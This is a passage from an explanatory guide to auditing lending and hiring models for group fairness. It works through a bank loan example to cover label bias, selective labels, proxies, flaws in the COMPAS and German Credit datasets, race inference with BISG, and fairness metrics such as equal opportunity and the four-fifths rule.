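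Some cost models also mispredict cost itself. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* found that, in data from six states, a standard Medicaid score underpredicted costs for Black patients and overpredicted them for white patients. Auditors should therefore compare groups on both the recorded label and an independent measure.

A company that can't collect a better label for everyone can still use a small sample to choose the least biased label available. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method for doing this and tests it on the three labels above with 1,024 patients. The company can also remove inputs. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) trained two models to predict cost, using a synthetic version of the data from Obermeyer and colleagues.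 One model had all 150 inputs, and the other had only the 128 that described current health. At every program size, the smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic conditions and enrolled more Black patients. This result contradicts the usual advice to give a model everything available, but it applies only when the label is a distorted measure of the real target.

### Missing people and selective labels

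Auditors should next compare the file with the people the decision affects. If group B supplies a third of applicants but a tenth of the records, the model has fewer examples from which to learn what predicts repayment in that group. Stoyanovich and colleagues make the same point about hiring, where groups that employers have seldom hired are scarce in the records of past employees. Counting records by group, branch and year usually reveals such gaps. If the bank never recorded group membership, the auditors have to estimate it first.

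Lenders' data also lacks repayment outcomes for the people they refused, a problem known as *selective labels*. Counting applicants will not reveal this gap. In the loan example, the bank accepted 1,300 of the 2,000 applicants. It would never learn that 80 of the people it refused in group A and 150 in group B would have repaid.

Using only the accepted borrowers distorts the audit. Among them, 90% repaid in each group, so the groups appear to have the same base rate. The bank's records also contain no wrong refusals, so the auditor would find nothing wrong.

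Training a model only on the applicants a bank accepted distorts its predictions. Suppose loan officers refused most applicants with employment gaps but accepted a few who brought a letter from a new employer. If nobody recorded the letters, the data will show that people with employment gaps repay well, and the model will be too generous to others with similar gaps. The model can also be too strict. If the bank accepted few people from one district and two of them happened to default, the model may refuse everyone there, and the bank will gather no evidence that this was a mistake.

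One remedy is to estimate the missing outcomes, which lenders call *reject inference*. The crudest version assumes that refused applicants would have repaid as often as accepted ones. Applying the 90% rate to the 700 refusals gives 180 wrong refusals in group A and 450 in group B, or 20% and 50% of each group's creditworthy applicants, twice the true 10% and 25%. A more careful version compares refused applicants with accepted ones who have similar records. This version assumes nothing outside the records, such as the employer's letter, influenced both the decision and the repayment. It also needs accepted and refused people with similar scores. With a strict threshold of 70, no accepted borrower scores below 70, so the bank would have to assume that the pattern above 70 continues below it.

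The bank could instead approve a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse. If it approves one in five, that means 40 people from group A, of whom about 16 would repay, and 100 from group B, of whom about 30 would. Multiplying the numbers who repay by five recovers the true totals of 80 and 150. The method needs much weaker assumptions, but the selection must be random, so officers can't veto the worst cases. The sampled applicants must also take up the loans on the usual terms, and the bank must wait to see who repays.

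In this example, about 94 of the 140 extra loans would go bad, which hurts the borrowers as well as the bank. Sampling only applicants who score between 60 and 70 would cost less, but it would reveal nothing about people with lower scores. For a lender that can afford it, a small random sample is still the best evidence on wrong refusals, because otherwise the lender has to rely on an assumption it can't test with its own records.

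### Missing and mistaken values

A dataset can include everybody and still describe one group less completely or accurately than another. Stoyanovich and colleagues note that values may be missing more often for one group, as when more women than men leave their age blank, and that survey data can be noisier for minorities. Auditors check for missing values by calculating the share of blanks in every column for each group.

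Suppose that length of employment is blank for 40 of the bank's applicants in group A and 120 in group B. Deleting the incomplete records would remove mostly group B applicants. Filling the blanks with zero would be worse, since the model would treat these applicants as if they had never worked. Analysts can keep "unknown" as a separate value, but then the model uses the blank as an input. If applicants at certain branches filled in a shorter form, the model would penalize people for where they applied. The auditors need to find out why the blanks are there before they choose a fix.

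Wrong values are harder to spot than blanks because they look like ordinary data. The auditors can draw perhaps 50 files at random from each group and compare them with the original documents, such as pay slips. They should also look for impossible values and for sudden changes when the bank introduced a new form or computer system.

### Proxies

Many companies try to prevent discrimination by deleting the column that records the protected characteristic. This often achieves little, because other inputs carry the same information. To measure how much of it remains, analysts train a separate model to predict the group from the remaining inputs and test it on records not used in training. They can give the model random pairs of people, one from each group, and measure how often it correctly identifies which person belongs to which group. A result of 50% is no better than chance, while 100%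 means that the inputs identify the group completely.

A result slightly above 50% is not a concern. In the loan example, 80% of group A and 60% of group B would repay, so an input that revealed only repayment would give a result of 60%. A result of 90% would mean that the inputs carry far more information about group membership than the difference in repayment can explain. To find which inputs matter, the analysts can repeat the test with each input alone, and again with each one left out. They need both versions because two inputs that reveal little separately, such as district and first language, may identify a group when combined.

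This test shows what a model could infer, but not how much the lending model relies on that information. It also can't detect a bad label. A company that deletes the group column can't run the test or compare results between groups, so it is safer to keep the column in a separate file for auditors.

Amazon's résumé-screening tool shows how hard proxies are to remove. Reuters reported in 2018 that the company had trained the tool on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers neutralized those terms but could not rule out other proxies, and Amazon abandoned the project.

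An input can also be both a proxy and a useful predictor. The lender Upstart used applicants' education, including which college they had attended. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, objected, and in 2020 the two agreed to an investigation by the law firm Relman Colfax, which found a legally relevant gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants. Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) discuss the case in a paper in Black and Stoyanovich's *Responsibility in the Data Science Lifecycle*. They warn that quick fixes such as removing sensitive columns often have little effect and can even widen the gap. They advise teams to trace a disparity to the choice that caused it.

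Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe one situation in which an input should be left out of a model. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. If the neighborhood has little effect on behavior, the person who lives there has probably committed fewer offenses, because each offense there is more likely to lead to an arrest. Including the address therefore raises that person's predicted chance of another arrest, even though their real risk of offending is lower. An input that is related in opposite directions to the recorded label and the true outcome makes the model worse at predicting the true outcome. Nobody has data on the true outcome, so analysts have to rely on what they know about how the records were produced.

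### Errors in the standard teaching files

Analysts often learn these methods on a few public datasets that have serious faults. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the data used in more than 500 research articles on fairness. COMPAS, the file on criminal defendants that Fleming used, appeared in 81 of them, and German Credit appeared in 35.

German Credit describes 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the file, warns of "severe errors" in the coding of the popular version. The most damaging error concerns sex, which the file combines with marital status in a single column. One code covers both single men and women who are or have been married, so nobody can recover the sex of a borrower with that code. Fabris and colleagues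 list eight papers from 2020 and 2021 that used sex from this file as the protected characteristic. R Documentation's *german.credit*, the manual page for a dataset in a fairness software package, describes a "Gender" column made by dropping the marital information, which can't separate men from women. Any gap such a study finds between "men" and "women" is between two mixed groups.

The popular version also reverses the codes for foreign workers, so that fewer than 5% of the borrowers appear to be German. This does not change a model's accuracy, because the two groups still have different codes, but it reverses the effect of being a foreign worker in any explanation of the model's decisions. Other problems come from how the bank's data were sampled. The file contains only loans that the bank granted, so a "wrong refusal" in a study of this file is someone the bank accepted. It also contains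 far more bad loans than the bank actually had, so a model trained on it without adjustment will overestimate the risk of default.

Researchers still use the file. *Representation Fidelity* (2026) uses it to study whether the data a system holds about people match how they describe themselves, and argues that the file's age and excess of bad loans matter less for that purpose than for credit scoring. That argument is reasonable, but it would not justify using the file to test a lending model.

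The COMPAS file has a different kind of fault. COMPAS is a commercial score that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. ProPublica collected the scores of people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and their criminal records up to April 1, 2016. To measure new crimes within two years, ProPublica should have kept only people assessed by April 1, 2014. Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that ProPublica had applied this cut-off to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did. The file therefore includes 998 extra reoffenders.

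| Measure | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| Reoffended within two years | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Of those scored medium or high risk, share who reoffended | 61% | 52% |
| Of those scored low risk, share who did not reoffend | 69% | 76% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share scored medium or high risk | 32.3% | 32.3% |

The last row does not change because it counts only people who did not reoffend, and the mistake added none of them. The share of reoffenders whom COMPAS had scored as low risk barely changes, because the extra people had much the same scores as the other reoffenders. ProPublica's best-known finding, that COMPAS wrongly labeled Black defendants as risky more often than white ones (44.8% versus 23.5%), therefore still holds. The correction does change the figures for how often people with a given label reoffended, which Northpointe,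 the maker of COMPAS, used in its defense.

Barenstein's reassurance applies only to the scores COMPAS had already assigned. A new model trained on the file will learn the inflated rate and tend to predict too many new crimes.

Fabris and colleagues point out that the label records new arrests, not new offenses, so differences in policing affect it. Even with the 998 people removed, a model could have equal error rates on this file but unequal error rates when measured against actual crime.

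Barenstein found the mistake by plotting the number of people by assessment date, separately for those who did and did not reoffend. After April 1, 2014, the plot for people who did not reoffend was empty. A bank can make the same mistake if it counts recent defaults but leaves out recent borrowers who are still repaying, and the same plot would reveal it. Northpointe's rebuttal had missed the error. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) identified other flaws in ProPublica's analysis in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, and say they could do so only because ProPublica had published its data and code.

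### Writing a datasheet

Auditors record what they learn in a datasheet, which stays with the file. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in 2018, with more than fifty questions about a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. A short version for the bank might look like this.

| Topic | Entry |
|---|---|
| Motivation | To train and audit the model that approves personal loans |
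| Composition | 2,000 applications, 1,000 each from groups A and B; repayment known for the 1,300 accepted, unknown for the 700 refused |
| Label | "Repaid" means that the borrower cleared the debt within 24 months, even if some payments were late; the file excludes all loans less than 24 months old |
| Collection | Online forms, and paper forms that branch staff typed in |
| Preprocessing | Analysts deleted no records and coded blank answers as "unknown" |
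| Known faults | Length of employment blank for 4% of group A and 12% of group B; cause under investigation |
| Proxies | Postal district and length of residence together predict group membership well |
| Unsuitable uses | Estimating how many refused applicants would have repaid; setting interest rates |
| Distribution | Modeling and audit teams only; group membership in a separate file |
| Maintenance | Credit data manager corrects errors and updates the file every quarter |

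The entries on known faults and unsuitable uses deserve the most care, because a later analyst can't work them out from the file. They help only if people read them. A corrected German Credit file and a report on the original's errors came out in 2019, but researchers were still extracting people's sex from the old version two years later. A company can reduce the risk that people miss these entries by requiring anyone who uses a dataset to cite the datasheet's version and date in the model's documentation.

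## Testing when group membership is not recorded

The bank in the loan example keeps each applicant's group in a separate file. A real lender that makes personal loans would probably have no such file, because American law generally bars it from asking applicants which group they belong to. Its auditors have to sort the applicants into groups some other way, and their errors can shrink or inflate the gap they are trying to measure.

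### Why the information is missing

Regulation B, in CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, bars creditors from asking about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex. The main exception is mortgages, for which lenders must ask and report the answers. Steptoe's *CFPB Substantially Scales Back Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule* reports that lenders making at least 1,000 small-business loans in both 2026 and 2027 must also start collecting the data on January 1, 2028. For other credit, the Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2003) kept the ban but created an exception for self-tests, in which a lender voluntarily checks its own compliance.

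The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets strict conditions for processing "special categories" of data such as ethnic origin, religion and health. Sex and age are not on that list, so auditors can often use ordinary records to check for gaps between those groups. The AI Act originally let only the providers of high-risk systems process special categories to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, widened this permission. The package took effect on July 27, 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

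According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new Article 4a also covers companies that use AI systems and providers of systems outside the high-risk class. High-risk providers may process the data only if this is "strictly necessary" and synthetic or anonymized data would not suffice. The company must also limit re-use, secure the data and delete it once it has corrected the bias.

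Even where a company is allowed to ask about group membership, many people don't answer. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) notes that health plans lack race data on most of their members, partly because it is expensive to collect and partly because people fear discrimination if they disclose it.

### Asking the applicants

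The simplest option is a voluntary question about group membership on the application form. An American lender that relies on the self-test exception must tell applicants that they need not answer, that it is asking in order to monitor its compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and that federal law forbids discrimination based on the answer or on a refusal to give one.

Self-reports mislead if the people who answer differ from those who don't. Suppose the bank asks after it has announced its decisions, and 60% of accepted applicants reply but only 30% of refused ones. In group A, 480 accepted and 60 refused applicants would answer, and in group B, 300 accepted and 150 refused. The acceptance rates would appear to be 89% and 67%, a gap of 22 points instead of the true 30. Asking before the decision avoids this, but then the bank has to keep the answers away from the people making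 the decisions. The National Law Review reports that the small-business rule requires a firewall of this kind.

A separate survey of a random sample is cheaper, and its answers are easier to keep separate from lending decisions. If the bank surveyed 400 applicants, split evenly between the two groups, and everyone replied, it could measure the 30-point gap to within about 9 points. That is precise enough for a gap this size but too rough for a 5-point gap or a small group.

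American lenders have a legal reason to prefer a survey. Under the CFPB's self-test rule, regulators and applicants generally can't use a test's results against the lender in an Equal Credit Opportunity Act case if the lender corrects any likely violation. The protection applies only to tests that create new information, such as surveys of applicants. It does not cover statistical analysis of existing loan files, so it probably does not cover analysis that infers race from the names and addresses in those files. The lender also loses the protection by voluntarily publishing the results, and the protection does not apply to suits brought only under state law.

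A trusted third party can hold the sensitive data instead of the bank. The bank would send its decisions to this intermediary, which would match them with group membership and return only the acceptance rate for each group. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) describes such arrangements as more transparent and often more reliable than inferring group membership. But the intermediary still has to obtain the data, and some people decline to answer.

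### Inferring race from surname and address

When nobody has asked, American auditors usually turn to Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Health researchers developed it, and the CFPB later adopted it for lending. It starts with the racial makeup of everyone in the census with a given surname, then adjusts this for where the person lives:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) ÷ the sum of the same product over all races

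Suppose there are only two groups, and 70% of people with an applicant's surname are White and 30% are Black. Suppose also that Black residents of the country are six times as likely as White residents to live in the applicant's area. Multiplying each group's share by its relative likelihood gives a weight of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for White and 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 for Black. The probability that the applicant is Black is therefore 1.8 ÷ (0.7 + 1.8) = 0.72.

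The second term is the share of the country's Black population that lives in the area. It is easily mistaken for the share of the area's residents who are Black, which is the more obvious figure to look up. With the national shares in the 2020 census (57.8% White and 12.1% Black), the area in this example would be about 56% Black and 44% White. Multiplying by 56% and 44% would give a probability of only 0.35, which is too low because the surname figures already reflect the larger number of White people nationally. An analyst who starts from the area's makeup must first divide each group's share of the area by its national share.

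The formula assumes that among people of the same race, surname and location are unrelated. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) gives an example where this assumption fails. Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese Americans count as one racial group in the census tables, but they tend to have different surnames and live in different places.

In 2013 the CFPB used BISG in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over auto loans to minority borrowers. Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee attacked the method as "junk science". Insurance regulators have since taken an interest in it. Xin and colleagues cite draft testing rules in Colorado and a circular in New York under which race could be inferred when insurers have no record of it.

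### How inferred groups distort the gap

To see what goes wrong, suppose the bank's 2,000 applicants come from two districts and the auditors know only the racial makeup of each.

| | Group A accepted | Group B accepted | All accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| District 1 | 680 of 800 (85%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 820 of 1,000 (82%) |
| District 2 | 120 of 200 (60%) | 360 of 800 (45%) | 480 of 1,000 (48%) |
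| Both | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 1,300 of 2,000 (65%) |

The auditors see only the last column and know that district 1 is 80% group A and district 2 is 80% group B. If they assign everyone to the most likely group for their district, they put all of district 1 in group A and all of district 2 in group B. The measured gap is then 82% minus 48%, or 34 points, while the true gap is 30.

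Assigning everyone to the majority group in their neighborhood can greatly overstate a gap in acceptance rates. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) describes a lender that accepts everyone in a rich neighborhood, where 70% belong to the advantaged group, and nobody in a poor one, where 30% do. The true gap is 40 percentage points, but the measured gap is 100. The method counts accepted members of the disadvantaged group as advantaged and rejected members of the advantaged group as disadvantaged, and both errors widen the measured gap.

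Chen and colleagues propose weighting by probability instead. Each applicant from district 1 counts as 0.8 of a person in group A and 0.2 of a person in group B, and the weights are reversed in district 2. The estimated acceptance rates are then 75.2% and 54.8%, a gap of about 20 points. This gap is too small because weighting assumes that the bank accepts neighbors at the same rate regardless of group, but it accepts group A 15 points more often within each district. The estimate therefore misses part of the unequal treatment of neighbors, which an auditor would most like to find. If the bank favored group B within districts, weighting would exaggerate the gap. Weighting is exact only when people with the same surname and address have the same chance of acceptance whatever their race.

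Chen and colleagues tested two ways of estimating racial gaps on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which they knew the applicants' stated race. They inferred race from location alone. Assigning each applicant to a group overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting applicants by their probability of belonging to each group understated them. Raising the probability required for assignment from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the overstatement and raised the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63%.

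Assigning each person to their most likely group can also make a gap look smaller. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) proves that this happens within any single area if names are unrelated to outcomes once race is taken into account. For example, if 10% of the people assigned to group A and 15% of those assigned to group B are in the wrong group, a 20-point gap will look like 15 points. Differences between areas can make the gap look larger, so the net effect depends on the data.

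Xin and colleagues found both effects in one dataset, which links North Carolina voters to average car insurance prices for their ZIP code, age and sex. Based on self-reported race, premiums were $2.66 a month higher for Black drivers than for White drivers. Based on inferred race, the difference was $3.42. For Asian drivers, the difference was $2.04 with self-reported race and $1.77 with inferred race. An audit that relied on inferred race would therefore have been too harsh on insurers over Black drivers and too lenient over Asian drivers.

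### Giving a range instead of a number

Kallus and colleagues prove that auditors generally can't determine the exact gap between groups from surnames and addresses, however many records they have. They can, however, find the smallest and largest gaps that fit the data.

In district 1, the bank accepted 820 of 1,000 applicants, and 200 applicants were from group B. It refused only 180 people, so it must have accepted at least 20 from group B, and it could have accepted all 200. In district 2, it accepted 480 people, and 200 applicants were from group A and 800 from group B. At least 280 of the people accepted must have been from group B, and all 480 could have been. Group B therefore received between 300 and 680 of the 1,300 acceptances. The gap in acceptance rates could be anything from 70 percentage points in favor of group A to 6 in favor of group B.

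Narrowing this range takes better information than the district figures. Suppose an auditor used surnames and addresses to sort the applicants into two sets of 1,000, one 95% group A and the other 95% group B, and the bank accepted 800 from the first set and 500 from the second. The same reasoning would put the gap between 20 and 40 percentage points.

Kallus and colleagues tested their method on 14,903 mortgage applications, using county and income to infer race. Every range it produced contained the true gap, but none ruled out a gap of zero. They had no surnames, which would probably have narrowed the ranges. They also tested the method on an algorithm for dosing the blood thinner warfarin, using genetic data, which predicted race much better. The ranges showed clearly that, among patients who needed a high dose, the algorithm was less likely to recommend one to Asian patients than to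 others.

The ranges are only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate them. If the people who apply for loans in a district differ in racial makeup from the people who live there, census figures will give the wrong range.

### How accurate is the inference?

*STRATA* (2025), which presents a competing model for fair-lending work, reports that BISG's overall error rate is 15.1% among Florida voters, but the rate differs greatly between groups. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, used data on more than 38 million voters in six southern states whose voter files record self-reported race. The table shows the share of these voters that BISG classified correctly when first names were added.

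| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 55.2% | 64.8% |
| Hispanic | 79.0% | 85.8% |
| Black | 77.8% | 76.0% |
| White | 90.6% | 91.9% |

Much of the difference between the sexes comes from women who take the surname of a husband of another race. In North Carolina, where old voter files show previous surnames, the method correctly classified only 10.9% of Hispanic women who had done this when it used their current surname, and 50.6% when it used their previous one. Regulation B lets lenders ask for the names under which an applicant has previously received credit, so some banks may already hold the previous surname.

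Standard BISG also relies on the address alone when a surname is too rare to appear in the Census Bureau's table. The latest table, released in April 2026, covers the 156,620 surnames that at least 100 people share and leaves out about 10% of the population. Dasanaike and Imai found that in Florida and North Carolina it lacked the surnames of 16% to 18% of Asian voters, compared with 6% to 11% of White voters. Their method instead estimates race from similar names, using a language model's numerical representations of names. A version trained on full names in four other southern states improved predictions for every racial group they tested.

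Chasalow and colleagues replace the census name table with lists of typical names for each group, which a language model can generate. Their estimates of gaps between groups were nearly identical to those from BISG. The method also worked on Lebanon's voter registry, where the groups are religious sects, so it may help auditors in countries that publish no table of names by race.

A third recent method, BIRDiE, corrects the gap itself by using differences in outcomes between surnames. It assumes that surnames are unrelated to outcomes among people of the same race who live in the same area. Dasanaike found that surnames taken at marriage violate this assumption, and that BIRDiE nearly doubled the gap in party support between Asian men and women. Most of these tests used registered voters, so a lender can't assume the same accuracy for its own applicants.

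### When to act on an inferred gap

The bank can act on an inferred gap when every value in the plausible range breaches the limit it set in advance. In the example with a range of 20 to 40 points, the smallest gap corresponds to acceptance rates of 55% for group B and 75% for group A. The ratio is 0.73, below the bank's trigger of 0.8, so the bank should look for the cause without waiting for better data. With only the district figures, the range includes zero, so the bank should collect real data first.

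The standard of proof should also depend on the remedy. Xin and colleagues recommend treating inferred race as a "diagnostic tool". Inferred race is enough to justify searching for a fairer rule that applies to everyone, since the search doesn't require knowing any one person's race. Deciding which individuals to compensate depends on each person's race, and assigning race at a probability of 0.72 would misclassify more than one applicant in four.

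A small inferred gap does not show that the bank treats groups equally, since weighting can hide unequal treatment of neighbors. The bank should survey applicants if the result is close to its limit, the method often misclassifies the group, or it wants to compare women of different races. The survey can also test the inference, since about 72% of applicants with an estimated probability of about 0.72 of being Black should say that they are.

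### The privacy objection

Privacy advocates object that a file listing people's ethnicity can leak or be used for the discrimination it was meant to prevent. EDRi, a European digital rights group, lists sensitive data in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) among the areas where the Omnibus weakens or complicates safeguards. According to Mondaq, the EU's data protection authorities had recommended allowing sensitive data to be processed only where the risk of harm from bias is sufficiently serious.

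A company that doesn't record group membership can still discriminate, but it can't find out whether it does. A bank that holds names and addresses can already infer race, so a ban on asking about it hinders honest audits more than deliberate discrimination. Storing group data separately, limiting access to it and deleting it promptly reduce the risk of a leak but can't eliminate it.

Inference also raises privacy concerns because a bank that uses BISG estimates people's race without telling them, and the estimates are often wrong. People who answer a survey know what the bank is recording and can refuse. Inference may also fall under European restrictions, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that information that indirectly reveals a sensitive trait can count as sensitive data. A voluntary survey whose answers loan officers never see is therefore easier to defend on privacy grounds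 than inference that applicants know nothing about.

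## Measuring differences between groups

Most measures of group fairness are calculated from a *confusion matrix*, a table that counts people by the decision they received and by their actual outcome. The bank needs one for each group.

| Group A | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Refused | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

| Group B | Would repay | Would default | Total |
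|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Refused | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The outcomes in the "refused" rows are an assumption of the example.

Auditors can calculate different rates from these tables by reading down a column or across a row. In group B's first column, the bank accepted 450 of the 600 people who would repay, or 75%. In the first row, 450 of the 500 people the bank accepted would repay, or 90%. The two rates are easy to confuse because both count the same 450 people.

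| Rate | Usual name | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, out of all applicants | Selection rate | 800 ÷ 1,000 = 0.80 | 500 ÷ 1,000 = 0.50 |
| Accepted, out of those who would repay | True positive rate | 720 ÷ 800 = 0.90 | 450 ÷ 600 = 0.75 |
| Accepted, out of those who would default | False positive rate | 80 ÷ 200 = 0.40 | 50 ÷ 400 = 0.125 |
| Would repay, out of those accepted | Positive predictive value | 720 ÷ 800 = 0.90 | 450 ÷ 500 = 0.90 |
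| Would repay, out of those refused | False omission rate | 80 ÷ 200 = 0.40 | 150 ÷ 500 = 0.30 |

The bank wrongly refused 150 people from group B and only 80 from group A. The last row still seems to favor group B, because a smaller share of its refused applicants deserved a loan. That share is smaller because the bank also refused 350 people from group B who would default.

Authors don't always use these names in the same way. *Fairness Metrics*, a 2020 comparison, defines positive predictive value (PPV) as in the table, but Pfisterer's 2024 textbook chapter, *Algorithmic Fairness*, uses "PPV" for the selection rate. For the bank, one definition gives both groups a rate of 0.90, while the other gives rates of 0.80 and 0.50. An audit report should therefore show the division used to calculate every rate.

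### Five measures of group fairness

Each of the following measures requires a different rate to be equal across groups.

| Measure | Requirement | Question | Interest it mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(accepted) is the same in A and B | Do the groups get loans equally often? | Each group as a whole |
| Equal opportunity | P(accepted, given would repay) is the same | Do creditworthy people have the same chance in each group? | Creditworthy applicants |
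| Equalized odds | Equal opportunity holds, and P(accepted, given would default) is the same | Does the bank make both kinds of error equally often? | All applicants, whether or not they would repay |
| Predictive parity | P(would repay, given accepted) is the same | Are loans to each group equally safe? | The lender |
| Calibration | P(would repay, given score s) is the same for every s | Does a score mean the same thing in each group? | Whoever relies on the score, such as a loan officer |

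The bank fails the first three and satisfies predictive parity. Calibration depends on the individual scores, which the confusion matrix leaves out.

An auditor can check demographic parity without knowing who would repay. Pfisterer notes that measures of this kind do not depend on labels, so a distorted label can't hide a gap. However, according to *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of the field, the measure ignores real differences between groups. For example, the bank could satisfy it by holding a lottery for 800 loans among group B's 1,000 applicants. On average, 320 of the winners would default and 120 creditworthy applicants would not get a loan.

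Equal opportunity avoids that problem by looking only at people who would repay, but its result depends on how the bank labels repayment. Suppose 100 of the 150 creditworthy applicants the bank refused in group B would pay one installment late, and the bank counts late payers as defaulters. Group B would then have only 500 people who "would repay", of whom the bank accepted 450. Group B's rate would rise to 0.90, the same as group A's, without the bank lending to anyone new.

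Equalized odds also compares acceptance rates among people who would default. The bank accepts 40% of them in group A and 12.5% in group B, a larger gap than in the other error rate. It is harder to say whom this gap harms, since a loan that ends in default hurts the borrower too. The bank could close the gap by refusing 55 more future defaulters from group A or by lending to 110 more from group B. Equalized odds treats these changes alike, although only the first would reduce the number of defaults.

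Predictive parity is the easiest outcome-based measure for a lender to compute because it uses only data on people who received loans. For the same reason, it can't detect how the bank treats the people it refuses. If the bank cancelled half of group B's approvals at random, it would make 250 loans to group B borrowers, of which about 225 would be repaid. Predictive parity would still hold at 90%, but the share of group B's creditworthy applicants who received a loan would fall from 75% to 37.5%.

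To check calibration, the auditors sort applicants by score. Suppose, for simplicity, that the bank's model gives only five scores.

| Score | Group A applicants | Of whom would repay | Group B applicants | Of whom would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 400 | 380 (95%) | 200 | 190 (95%) |
| 90 | 200 | 180 (90%) | 200 | 180 (90%) |
| 80 | 200 | 160 (80%) | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| 60 | 100 | 60 (60%) | 125 | 75 (60%) |
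| 20 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 375 | 75 (20%) |

The score is perfectly calibrated, and a threshold of 70 reproduces the two confusion matrices. But a calibrated score can leave out information about one group. Suppose the bank stopped checking the employment records of group B's 600 weakest applicants and gave them all the same score. Since 230 of the 600 would repay, a score of 38 would be calibrated. The bank would then refuse all 600, including the 100 who had scored 80. Calibration also depends on the label. Impact-Pro's scores were about equally accurate for both races as predictions of cost, but not as predictions of health.

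No ordinary model could make all five measures hold for these two groups, because their base rates differ. An auditor who calculates all five will therefore nearly always find that at least one fails.

### Ratios and differences

After choosing a rate, an auditor can compare two groups by subtracting one group's rate from the other's or dividing the two. The bank's selection rates differ by 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, or 30 percentage points, and their impact ratio is 0.50 ÷ 0.80 = 0.625.

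The ratio of two groups' selection rates and the difference between them can rank systems differently. Suppose one employer hires 2% of men and 1% of women, while another hires 80% of men and 40% of women. The ratio is 0.5 at both, but the differences are 1 and 40 percentage points. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) argues for the ratio because it removes the effect of scale, so a model can't look fair merely because all its rates are low. The four-fifths rule also uses the ratio. But the difference is a better guide to how many people are affected. Hiring women at the same rate as men would mean 10 more jobs per 1,000 female applicants at the first employer and 400 at the second. Reporting both measures, along with the rates themselves, takes little extra work.

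The ratio between two groups' rates changes when the auditor counts refusals instead of acceptances, as Watkins and Chen (2024) point out in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*. If a bank accepts 98% of group A and 95% of group B, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.97, which is close to parity, but the bank refuses group B two and a half times as often as group A. The difference between the groups is 3 percentage points either way.

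Equal opportunity has the same problem in the loan example. The bank approves 75% of creditworthy applicants in group B and 90% in group A, a ratio of 0.83, which would pass a four-fifths test. But the wrong refusal rates are 25% for group B and 10% for group A, so creditworthy applicants in group B are two and a half times as likely to be turned away. The bank avoided this ambiguity by limiting the difference in wrong refusal rates to 5 percentage points.

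Neither 5 points nor 0.8 has a scientific basis. Pfisterer uses a tolerance of 5 points to illustrate the method and calls the figure arbitrary. Watkins and Chen trace the four-fifths rule to California guidance from 1972 but found no official reason for the number. They cite an account by people involved that describes it as a compromise between those who wanted 70% and those who wanted 90%. Regulation B, which covers lending, does not mention the rule.

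Software has nonetheless spread the 0.8 threshold well beyond hiring. *Aequitas* (2018) describes an open-source audit toolkit that lets users set their own limit and offers 0.8 as an example. Watkins and Chen found that the toolkit's sample report passed any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25, even ratios of false positive rates. Of the toolkits they surveyed, only Microsoft's Fairlearn suggested no limit. A pass from such a tool means only that the ratio fell within a chosen range.

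### The reference group

Every ratio needs a group as its denominator. The four-fifths rule, as the EEOC (2024) publishes it, uses the group with the highest selection rate. Watkins and Chen criticize a definition common in computer science that uses the majority group instead. The two definitions give the same answer only if the majority group also has the highest selection rate. *Aequitas* lists three choices: the largest group, the group with the lowest value on the measure, or a historically favored group.

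With two groups, switching the denominator only inverts the ratio. The bank's 0.625 becomes 0.80 ÷ 0.50 = 1.6, so it accepts group A 1.6 times as often. With more groups, the choice can change the conclusion, as New York City's rules for hiring tools show. Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using certain automated tools to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) set out the required calculations in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

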